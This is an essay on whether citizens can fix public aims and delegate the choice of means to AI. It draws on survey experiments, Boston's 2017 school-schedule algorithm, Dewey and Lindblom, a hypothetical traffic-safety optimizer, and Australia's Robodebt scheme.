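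A method can express an attitude toward the people subject to it. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, argue that much of morality and constitutional law depends on this. They use "expression" to mean the way an action manifests a state of mind, such as respect or contempt. An action can express a state of mind without being meant to communicate it, as when a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal although she hopes nobody notices. It can also express an attitude that the person acting doesn't have. If lawmakers deny Black citizens the vote only to please white voters, the law expresses contempt even if none of the lawmakers feels any.

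On this theory, what matters is whether the goal is an acceptable reason for the act. A daughter may stay away from her sick mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her, or because hospitals are unpleasant. Staying away for her own comfort is callous, though comfort is a perfectly good reason to turn off the television. Similarly, a benefits agency might close its public counter for a month because the staff have a contagious illness, or because people who can't get help will give up their claims, leaving fewer payments to get wrong. Closing a counter is sometimes right, and a fall in claims is welcome when people have found work, but treating poor people's discouragement as a reason to close the counter shows contempt for them.

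An AI system that recommended the closure would feel no contempt, but on this theory that doesn't excuse the state. Anderson and Pildes think a democratic state is a collective agent that can have its own purposes and attitudes. If officials told the system to count every avoided payment as a gain, the state has accepted discouragement as a reason, even if no one thought about discouraged claimants. The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticized expressive theories, and Anderson and Pildes replied that he had confused expression with communication. Adler answered that he had only discussed theories about the linguistic meaning of laws, and agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue". His criticism therefore leaves their version largely untested.

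Finally, the method determines who has to justify their position to whom. An agency can recover a debt from a family by asking a court for an order, or it can deduct the money from its next payment to the family and let them appeal. Even if both methods recover the same sums from the same families, going to court requires the agency to persuade a judge before it takes anything, whereas with automatic deductions the family has to persuade the agency to return money it has already taken.

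Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, identify three ways in which delegation to AI can change this relationship. Officials and citizens may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions (*assessability*), the agency may lose the staff and skills it would need to take the work back (*dependency*), and people may have no clear way to challenge a decision (*contestability*). These problems can arise even when the system pursues the right aim. For example, an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may recover the right debts and still be unable to change course when voters ask it to.

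### Do people judge governments only by results?

Surveys can show whether people judge a government by its results alone, though they can't settle whether citizens have a moral claim over means. Such evidence matters particularly for Christiano's ideal of public equality, which depends on what people can see.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarizes the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural fairness, which concludes that people comply because they regard authorities and their procedures as proper, not only because they benefit from the outcomes. People also accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority gives an explanation they can follow and signals neutrality, respect and a willingness to hear them. Abiri infers that an AI system could perform perfectly and still not be recognized as a rightful authority. But much of Tyler's work concerns police officers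 and judges, who deal with people in person, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

Other research suggests that citizens want less involvement. In *Stealth Democracy*, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans dislike taking part in politics and would happily leave decisions to people they trusted. Such citizens don't want to vote on investigation methods, but they can still care which methods others choose. A patient may hate discussing treatments and still be furious to learn that a drug company paid her doctor to pick one. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think that Americans worry most about decision-makers who serve themselves. This could count in favor of AI, which has no career to advance, as long as the people who run it don't use it for their own gain.

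Several experiments have tested reactions to AI more directly. Lünich and Starke ran one in April 2019, before their study of wind farms. The 572 participants came from a German online panel that was not representative of the population. Each read a short text about how the European Union divides its yearly budget. In one version politicians decided, in another AI decided alone, and in a third AI made proposals that politicians passed. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget, so only the process differed. People who read that AI decided alone rated the process about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale of how fair, satisfactory and appropriate it was. They were also less willing to accept the decision, by about the same amount. When politicians passed AI's proposals, these ratings did not differ detectably from those for politicians alone, but people still thought citizens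 had less influence.

These results are evidence against the idea that people care only about outcomes. They are weaker evidence about the division between aims and means, because splitting a budget among transport, the environment and scientific exchange is largely a choice between aims. Respondents may have objected to AI making that choice, and a defender of the division would object to that too.

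Choosing sites for wind turbines is closer to choosing means. In summer 2022, Lünich and colleagues asked each of 1,205 Germans to evaluate one of two procedures. Either AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a public authority had to approve them. People rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when AI made the proposals. The researchers detected no difference in how fair people thought the procedure was, how well they expected it to meet its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. The disadvantage for AI is small, especially since the comparison was with a citizens' council, which ordinary planning rarely includes. This result fits the indifference premise much better than the budget experiment does.

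People are also more cautious about AI doing harder tasks. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, analyzed November 2024 surveys of 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI doing simple routine tasks was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it fell to 2.23 and 2.75. People who thought AI had many beneficial uses were much more supportive, so expected results matter too.

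Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, separated some of these considerations in a British conjoint experiment, which randomly varied several features of a described system to see which ones changed people's answers. The systems processed applications for visas and parking permits. High accuracy and lower cost made people more willing to accept a system, as we would expect if they were indifferent to the means. But so did an appeals process, greater transparency and the absence of a private company. Some of these features may have reassured people that the results would be good, since an appeals process, for instance, also corrects mistakes.

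An experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that explanation is incomplete. They gave people in the UK descriptions of human-led or AI-enabled services in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In all three areas, when the description emphasized AI's efficiency gains, trust in government rose, but people felt they had less control. When it emphasized that people could not understand, reverse or challenge the delegation to AI, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Respondents could therefore welcome better results and still feel a loss of control.

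Feeling that a process is legitimate, however, is different from having a say in it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 181 people, all of whom encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some used a visualization that showed predicted support for policies alongside personal experiences that other participants had told an AI interviewer. They rated the decisions as more legitimate and expressed more trust than the others did. That may be a good thing, since people who lose a vote have reason to understand those who won. But a government could also use such a tool to make people content with a method that wrongs them. So neither acceptance nor anger proves whether the authorities have respected people's claims.

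### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district tried to let teenagers sleep later. Research linked later starts to better sleep and test scores, and superintendent Tommy Chang said that later high school starts were "what the community has asked for", according to Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. The district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to compute the best schedule. This looked like a clear case of a public aim and a technical choice of means.

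The School Committee approved the policy on December 6, and the district published the new times the next day. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27% to more than 94%. The district scheduled many elementary schools to start earlier to keep bus costs down. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 84% of the city's 125 public schools would get new times. One elementary school, the Mendell, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 9:30, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

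Parents gathered more than 5,300 signatures within days (adamg, *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*, 2017). They objected that earlier dismissals would leave families paying for after-school care (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). The district dropped the plan on December 22. Chang wrote that the schedules achieved the academic goal but had disrupted families more than the district intended (Boston Magazine, *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*).

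Most of the parents' complaints were about results. They worried about childcare bills, their jobs and small children getting up in the dark. This suggests that they wanted to limit disruption to family life, an aim the mandate had left out. Parents don't seem to have objected to optimization as such. The district used the MIT team's algorithm to plan bus routes for two years running, and in summer 2017 it cut the bus fleet by 7%, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Even large changes to a bus route need not affect when a parent has to leave work.

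A 2024 essay on the blog Interfluidity argues that people often mistake disagreements about aims for disagreements about means. In the financial crisis, for example, governments made financial stability the priority and then naturally asked bankers how to achieve it. The bankers recommended rescuing banks, while indebted homeowners struggled. People who seemed to be arguing about the method were really arguing about whether stability should have come first.

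But an unstated aim explains only part of the anger in Boston. The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff and held 17 community meetings, so it could fairly say it had asked people what they wanted. But it had not effectively shown families how their own schedules would change or let them try the model, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). One parent told Chang at a meeting that his algorithm did not value their children. The parent was objecting to the attitude behind the plan, which a better childcare budget would not fully address. When the district gave way, another parent was pleased that officials had listened, according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

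The protest also preserved a seriously unequal schedule, in which only 10% of white elementary students started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black students and 27% of Latino students. Under the new plan, just under half of each group would have started that early, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). The plan would have made the burden more equal by increasing it for every group, which families could reasonably dislike. Chang made his case for fairness to a mostly white group of parents. If citizens can exercise a claim over means only by protesting, those with the time and confidence to protest will get more of what they want.

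### Turning objections into instructions

A defender of indifference can accept nearly all of this and reply that such concerns belonged among the aims or constraints from the start. Boston could have told the MIT team that no school's start time may move by more than an hour. That limit would have ruled out the Mendell's change, though it might have required more buses or meant fewer late starts for teenagers. The algorithm could still have set every start time.

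Such a limit leaves the means open. If each of the 125 schools could start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, there would be 3<sup>125</sup> possible schedules, or about 4 × 10<sup>59</sup>. Under the one-hour limit, every school would still have at least two permitted times, so before considering the bus budget, at least 2<sup>125</sup> schedules would remain, or about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>, which is too many to check by hand.

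Rewriting also works well for secret surveillance, provided the legislature bans it. Making privacy one more aim would change the objection, which is that the surveillance is wrong, not that it is expensive. If the objective function treated a month of secret surveillance as a cost of $5,000, the system would follow any claimant from whom it expected to recover more than that. A weight suits burdens better, since most people accept some extra inconvenience for a large enough public benefit and disagree about how much.

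Expressive objections are harder to translate because they condemn neither an act nor a goal by itself. The legislature can't sensibly ban closing counters or oppose a fall in claims. But Anderson and Pildes define a norm for expressing an attitude as a rule about what to count or reject as a reason. Designers can apply such a rule to an objective function by excluding money the agency saves because eligible people gave up, so that the system gains nothing from discouraging them.

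Here citizens have to examine the means more closely than the division of labor suggests. Someone must notice that some of the savings come from discouraged claimants, and the agency must estimate how many there are. If the legislature avoided this work by telling the system to "treat claimants with respect", the system would have to judge which letters, questions and delays are respectful, and citizens would have delegated the judgment they wanted to keep.

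Concerns about accountability can also be written as constraints. A law might bar the agency from deducting a debt until someone outside the agency has heard the family's appeal. It might also require the legislature to approve every method the agency uses. Both rules limit what the agency may do, but under the second, elected representatives end up choosing the means.

Any objection to a method can be rewritten as an instruction not to use that method. If every such instruction counts as a constraint, the indifference premise can never be shown false and has no bearing on who should choose. For example, 125 rules that each fixed one school's start time would leave the algorithm with only one possible schedule. The premise has content only if constraints are general rules that many different plans could satisfy. The one-hour limit is such a rule, but a demand to see the finished schedule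 and send it back is not, because it gives families a say over a particular plan.

AI would still have a great deal to do if citizens could send plans back. Interfluidity's essay argues that experts should offer the widest range of options that might be reasonable under someone's values, along with the consequences and uncertainties of each. Boston's families, for example, could have compared three schedules: one that moved no school by more than an hour, one that kept the bus budget fixed, and one that gave teenagers the latest possible start. They would have been choosing among means, and the algorithm would still have worked out every start time and bus route.

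## Can aims be fixed before the means are known?

If Boston's families had compared three finished schedules, some would probably have learned what they wanted from the comparison. A parent who had supported later high school starts might have found that she cared more about how early her younger child had to get up. This is a problem for the separability premise, which holds that citizens settle their aims before the AI starts work. Even if an AI system made no mistakes and added no values of its own, the premise could fail because people might have no finished aim to give the system.

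### Aims as working guesses

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that aims can be separated from means. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described an aim as a consequence that people foresee and use to guide what they are doing now. He argued that people threw and shot things before there were any targets. They liked some of the results, began to aim at those, and then made targets so that shooting would mean more to them. A sailor similarly steers by the idea of a port, and Dewey thought that reaching the port begins one activity as much as it ends another. He wrote of "endless ends" because new activities keep having new consequences, which give people new aims.

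Dewey also distinguished an aim from a wish. People had long dreamed of flying, but flying became an aim only when they studied how birds stay up despite being heavier than air. By this standard, "reduce overpayments" is a wish until somebody knows what causes overpayments and how to prevent them. Dewey warned that people who skip this study fall back on what they are used to doing. An agency that has always investigated families may interpret the instruction as a request for more investigations, and an AI system trained on the agency's records could learn to do the same.

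Dewey accepted that only consequences can justify a means, but he wanted people to count all of them. Someone who looks only at the result he likes makes the same mistake as a person who holds a finger close to his eye and decides it is larger than the mountain behind it. In a text reprinted after his death, Dewey (1964) added that the idea of a house differs from the finished house, and that people form the idea partly from the means they expect to use. Legislators who vote to reduce overpayments may picture clerks catching fraudsters, not an AI system that lowers the total by discouraging people from applying.

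In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house with pigs in it burns down by accident. People searching the ruins touch a roasted pig, burn their fingers, put them in their mouths and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they shut pigs in a house and set fire to it. Dewey pointed out that if an end has its value entirely apart from the means, there is nothing absurd about this, since the people get the roast pork they wanted. Their method looks foolish only when we consider the houses it destroys and the other ways to cook a pig.

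A defender of separability can answer that the people in the story also wanted houses. If they had said so, a competent planner would have suggested an oven. So the story shows that stating one aim and leaving out the others is dangerous, which is a weaker conclusion than Dewey wanted.

Dewey's stronger claim was that people can't know how much they value an aim until they know what achieving it takes and what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who reaches a deep ditch. The only log she could use to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She now has good reason to give up on the lake. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an aim as fixed before investigating its means and consequences. He wanted people to treat their value judgments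 as hypotheses, and to test them by acting on them and seeing whether they like the results.

This example isn't decisive either, because the woman presumably already preferred not to be injured or eaten when she set out. A planner who knew this could have told her to stay at home. The encyclopedia's example of a man buying a suit is more difficult for separability. He usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit to interview for a job that pays much more than his current one. He might decide that style matters more this time, or that durability doesn't matter because he will wear the suit once. He might also expect his tastes to change when he has more money. Dewey argued that the man has to decide how much each quality counts when he sees the suits and thinks about what he needs one for. An assistant who perfectly followed his usual weights would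 have bought the wrong suit.

Dewey conceded that people can't question everything at once. Whenever they deliberate, they have to treat some of the things they care about as settled, though they may question those later. His view is therefore less of a problem for letting citizens choose aims and AI choose means, since aims can stay fixed for a while. It also suggests that aims and means are safest to separate when the choice is familiar, as when a man sends an assistant to buy his tenth identical pair of work trousers.

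In Dewey's examples, the person who discovers the drawbacks of pursuing an aim also has the right to change it. A woman who comes to a ditch on her way to a lake can turn around. When citizens choose aims and AI chooses means, the AI discovers the drawbacks, but only the citizens may change the aim. Unless someone tells them about the drawbacks, the AI will keep pursuing the original aim.

### Choosing values and policies together

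The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related argument about government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought administrators facing complex problems compared a few policies that differed slightly from the current one, chose among values and policies at the same time, and were right to do so. Textbooks told them to list and rank their values first, then look for the policy that best served those values.

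One of his examples is an official who must move tenants out of buildings that the city plans to demolish. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction with residents of the areas they move to, and persuade people without forcing them. A general ranking of these aims would not help much, because their relative importance depends on how much of each is at stake. If two plans differ only in that one is a month faster and the other causes less friction, the official needs to decide only whether saving that month is worth the extra friction.

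Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about values. Liberals and conservatives in Congress had both supported extending old-age insurance, for different reasons. A council might agree to simplify a benefits form because half its members want to save money and the other half want to help families. If the council had to state its aim first, they might argue for a year and never simplify the form.

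Lindblom argues partly that human administrators have too little time and information to compare every option. AI weakens that argument because it can examine thousands of plans, including some very different from the current one. But it doesn't weaken his argument about values. Even with unlimited time, an AI would need someone to tell it whether a month's delay is worse than a quarrel between neighbors, and Lindblom's official often couldn't say until she saw the specific options.

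### A city tries to reduce traffic deaths

Reducing traffic deaths sounds like a more settled aim than most. Suppose that a city of 500,000 people has 40 traffic deaths a year, and its council tells an AI system to reduce them as far as possible with $5 million a year. The system finds four measures. Assume for simplicity that its forecasts are accurate and that the measures' effects can be added together.

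| Measure | Deaths prevented per year | Yearly cost to the city | What residents would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit on all streets | 9, mostly pedestrians and cyclists | $3 million | Two extra minutes of travel a day on average |
| Ban on motorcycles | 7, nearly all riders | $1 million | 8,000 people have to sell their bikes |
| Closing footpaths beside main roads after dark | 6, all pedestrians | $1 million | People without cars stay in more at night |
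| Rebuilding dangerous junctions | 5, of all kinds | $20 million | Years of roadworks |

The system recommends the first three measures, which together prevent 22 deaths for exactly $5 million. It has done what the council asked, but many residents would be appalled.

Closing the footpaths is the easiest mistake to explain. People wanted to get around without being killed, and "fewer traffic deaths" expressed that poorly. Hardly anyone wants pedestrians to be safe because they have stopped walking, and most people would have said so if asked in advance. The mistake shows that the instruction was incomplete, which is a serious problem, but not that aims can't be fixed before the means are known.

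The motorcycle ban is different because, before the council saw the table, many residents had probably never considered whether a city should stop adults from risking their own lives. Some will look at the seven deaths and support the ban, while others will realize that they care mainly about people killed by someone else's driving. A questionnaire sent out beforehand would have recorded guesses, because people form their opinion by thinking about the ban, the riders and the seven deaths together.

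The lower speed limit raises the question of whether many small delays can outweigh a death, which people seldom discuss when they talk about road safety. A delay of two minutes a day for 500,000 people adds up to about 6 million hours a year. That is 676,000 hours, or 77 years, for each death prevented, which is roughly a lifetime. Someone who thinks small delays add up may conclude that the limit takes away as much life as it saves, while someone else may think that no number of two-minute delays is equivalent to a death. Both could have voted for "reduce traffic deaths" without discovering that they disagreed.

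The junction example shows why Dewey regarded every end as a means to something further. The council presumably wants to prevent traffic deaths because it wants people to live. If spending $20 million a year on ambulance crews would save twelve people from dying of heart attacks, the council has a reason to fund the crews instead of the junctions, but an AI system that can only consider traffic deaths will never suggest this.

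Suppose the council finally chooses the speed limit and the junctions, preventing 14 deaths for $23 million when it could have prevented 22 for $5 million. This plan is much worse by the original instruction, but it may be better by the council's current aim, which is something like letting everyone travel without being killed by other people. The aim could change again once the measures are in place. Residents who never voted for quieter streets may find that they like them and want more.

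The council could have avoided some of this by choosing a vaguer aim, such as "safe streets". Nothing in the table would have given it reason to revise that aim, but the aim would also have allowed every measure listed there, leaving the system to decide what safety means.

### Who makes a vague aim definite?

The philosopher Henry Richardson took up this problem in *Democratic Autonomy* (2003). In *Selected works in Political Philosophy*, he describes the book as a study of what rule by the people looks like in the modern administrative state. He argues that citizens must reach reasonable compromises through fair deliberation that aims at the truth. Christiano, who wants citizens to choose aims definite enough to guide policy, commented on the book in a 2005 symposium.

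In Richardson's account, aims are largely made definite in *rulemaking*, when an agency turns a law into detailed rules. A law may require a transport department to make streets reasonably safe. The department then has to decide whether riders who accept the risk count as much as children crossing the road, and that decision specifies the aim. If the department believes it only picks means, it will treat the decision as technical and see no reason to let citizens argue about it. Richardson worries that such an agency dominates people, because it binds them with choices in which they had no proper part.

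*Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?* (2009) calls this a process-based objection, meaning that it concerns the procedure itself and would apply even if the results were good. Officials have more power than the average citizen over how to carry out a policy, and this inequality may be unjustified because it is undemocratic. Richardson thinks modern societies need bureaucracies and proposes reforms to stop them from dominating people. The article concludes that his reforms don't fit with Weber's analysis of bureaucracy. To the extent that a country adopted the reforms, it would be replacing its bureaucracies with something else.

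Richardson could accept this without much loss, since democrats don't need to preserve bureaucracy in Weber's sense. The conclusion is more awkward for anyone who wants AI to pursue public aims. An obedient system that applies its instructions to every case is closer to Weber's model than any human office has been, so the same objection would apply to it. Its defenders might reply that software is not a citizen and has no political power. But then the people who configure the system hold more power than ordinary citizens, and they are usually fewer than the officials they replace.

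Stephen Turner, who has written with George Mazur about making democratic theory more democratic, describes how public debate becomes law and law becomes administration, with each step adding discretion that separates citizens from the state's agents. He points out that these agents have their own interests, and that the extensive state people ask for is hard to control. Turner also criticizes thinkers who defend officials' discretion because it serves the true aims of democracy. His criticism would also apply to an AI system that changed the aim "reduce traffic deaths" to one it predicted citizens would prefer, since predicting a vote, even accurately, is no substitute for holding it.

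### Two kinds of learning

König and Wenzelburger (2021) argue in *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism* that democracies learn differently from algorithms. An algorithm processes data to get better at a goal that somebody has already defined, while democratic politics is a way of finding out what the goals should be. On this view, AI may not improve aims along with means, even though it learns from results as agencies do.

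They give several reasons why the first kind of learning can't replace the second. A credit-scoring system can learn because old records show who failed to repay a loan. Engineers call such known outcomes the *ground truth*. No records show which side was right about abortion, so a system has nothing to train on. Many policies take years to have an effect, and even when crime falls, people who dislike the governing party may not give it credit. Citizens may also regret a decision they once approved of.

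König and Wenzelburger's deeper point is that citizens can always break with the past and look at an old question differently, as many societies have done with the roles of men and women over the last century. Suppose a government in 1955 had told a system to support families in which the father worked and the mother stayed at home. The system could have improved every year, and by 1985 it would have been extremely good at serving an aim that much of the public no longer had. Better data would not have made it stop unless someone had already decided that the public's changing opinions should count.

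They accept the division between aims and means under some conditions. Once elections and legislatures have set the goals, they think algorithms can help choose policy instruments if the objectives are clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. They compare this to analyzing large records of drug use to find out which treatments work. But they add that issues with settled aims can become political again, and that value judgments return when somebody has to decide exactly what the system should optimize. This limits their own division, because a city can be confident that an aim is stable enough for an algorithm only if people can keep arguing about it, and sometimes they will argue about the means.

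A language model can now suggest aims and draft arguments for them, so the contrast between the two kinds of learning is less sharp than it was when König and Wenzelburger wrote. But their case rests on citizens' freedom to change their minds, which does not depend on what the software can do.

### Setting aims for a limited time

A defender of the division can accept most of this and propose that citizens fix their aims provisionally. The council adopts "reduce traffic deaths" for four years while the AI system works on it, then reviews the results and decides whether to keep the aim. Businesses and governments have always worked roughly like this. The proposal also fits Dewey's view that people should treat their aims as hypotheses, since a hypothesis has to stay the same long enough to be tested.

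The review can become a formality if the old aim continues whenever the council is too busy to discuss it. A stricter rule would make the system's authority expire unless the council votes to renew it. The council would also need a report that covers more than the number of deaths. The report should describe side effects that nobody had listed, since residents may object to them, and explain which measures the system rejected and why.

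It is hard to decide when to review an aim, because chance can hide a policy's effect for years. In a city that averages 40 traffic deaths a year, a typical year differs from the average by about six. Rebuilding the junctions prevents five deaths a year, too few to detect from one year's figures. Even if the council compared the ten years before the change with the ten years after it, the expected difference of 50 deaths would be less than twice the typical chance variation of about 27. A council that reviews the aim every four years therefore has to rely on measures that change sooner, such as injuries and driving speeds. Choosing these proxies is another judgment about what the aim means.

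Scheduled review also works badly when the means can't be undone, because an aim that citizens may revise in four years is only provisional if they can still act on the revision. The council can raise a speed limit again in an afternoon, but it can't return the years in which a family avoided going out at night, and it may no longer have the staff to do things differently.

Accepting this reply means giving up separability in its original form, because citizens settle their aims only provisionally and reconsider them after learning about the means. That may well be enough for a workable division of labor, but citizens then have to find out regularly what the AI is doing and what trade-offs it is making, which is part of the effort the division was supposed to spare them.

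### Looking at the consequences first

The other reply is that AI could make this process much faster. Lindblom's official could compare only a few plans, and Dewey's villagers had to burn down some houses to learn what they lost by roasting pork that way. A system that predicts consequences could show the council the table of four measures before the council adopted any of them. The council might then change its aim, ask for new plans and change the aim again within a month, without anyone being hurt. König and Wenzelburger similarly think strong evidence that an instrument won't work could persuade politicians not to try it.

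This is probably the best use of AI that the discussion of separability suggests, and it would improve on how most cities decide things now. But it abandons the order the premise describes, because citizens see the means before they commit to an aim. It also gives whoever selects the plans considerable influence. If the system had left the junctions out of the table because they exceeded the budget, the council might never have realized it was willing to spend more. People with something to gain can also interfere with the information. König and Wenzelburger cite a data dashboard in Milan that politicians partly manipulated to make the city look good before it hosted the 2015 world's fair.

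Forecasts also cover only the consequences someone thought to include. A system can estimate that a lower speed limit will add two minutes of travel to the average day, but it may miss that children will start playing in the street. Even a forecast that included the children could be wrong about how much residents would enjoy seeing them there, or how soon the noise would annoy them.

Prediction works best where many cities have tried the same measure and recorded what happened, and people there have mostly had time to work out what they think of it. When a policy is new, the system has the least data for predicting its effects, and citizens are most likely to change their minds about the aim.

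## What happened in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Two governments have already pursued a goal similar to the benefits agency's, reducing overpayments, and automated much of the work. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, often without evidence that they owed it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received. Both governments were still paying compensation in late 2026.

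### How Robodebt invented debts

Scott Morrison, who became Australia's social services minister in December 2014 and later prime minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected a package in the May 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering money from people who had underreported their wages.

Australians on income support report their wages every fortnight, and the payment falls as wages rise. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, could see how much each person's employers had reported to the tax office, but only as a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, a difference between the two records was a reason to investigate. Officers contacted the recipient, read the file and could require information from the employer before they decided whether a debt existed, according to extracts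 from the later public inquiry on the website of Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data alone, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

The software divided the annual total by 26 to compare it with fortnightly reports, a method called *income averaging*. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated).

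| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Wages after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | Not relevant | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,435. Averaging also understates her wages by A$1,000 in every fortnight she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she received no benefits then.

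Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, and it can give the right answer even when wages are uneven. Under the same rule, a person on benefits who earns A$200 one fortnight and A$600 the next should lose A$300 over the two fortnights, and averaging her wages to A$400 gives the same result. The method is least accurate for people who work for part of the year and claim for the rest. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

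### Who had to prove what

When the software found a discrepancy, the department asked the recipient to explain it online. If she didn't reply, or couldn't show that the figures were wrong, the department charged her a debt based on her averaged wages. It then took the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need to account for a casual job they had held years before.

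This reversed the burden of proof. Normally, someone who claims that another person owes money has to produce evidence. Here the department started with a guess, and the recipient had to produce evidence against it. People who had lost their payslips, moved house or been ill were therefore more likely to end up with a debt, although none of this made them more likely to have been overpaid.

Robodebt also broke the law, because the Social Security Act required the department to work from what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight. Australia's parliament had already chosen part of the means, and officials replaced it with a different method.

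### The legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and the law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told Morrison in writing that the plan would need legislative change, and he agreed that they should work on it. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It left out averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

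This account comes from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) quotes the Commission at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan still relied on averaging and never asked why the legal problem had disappeared. Morrison rejected its findings about him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

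By the end of 2016, journalists and welfare groups were criticizing the inaccurate debts, and some people suggested that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated and found in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the office during the Ombudsman's investigation.

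Meanwhile, individual recipients were winning appeals. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it in other cases. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing important first-instance rulings on social security so that people with the same problem could find out that others had won.

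### The Amato case and the end of the scheme

Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019, before the court had to decide the case, the government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders state that officials had "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports.

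Two months earlier, the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and later canceled the old ones and promised refunds. Because it had conceded Amato's case, the court never had to examine what officials had known.

Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who received letters but no averaged debt. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's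 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### Inquiries and compensation in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023 and described the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism", according to SBS. Its recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and, where agencies automate, a clear way for people to seek a review and access for experts to the rules and algorithms.

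The documents it published also led to a second compensation settlement. In 2021 the court had approved a class action settlement under which the government paid A$112 million. Two members of the class action went back to court in 2024, arguing that the new documents supported a claim of *misfeasance in public office*. This claim requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and likely to harm someone, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. The government agreed to settle again, and Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the years from 2017, but no court has decided it because the parties settled.

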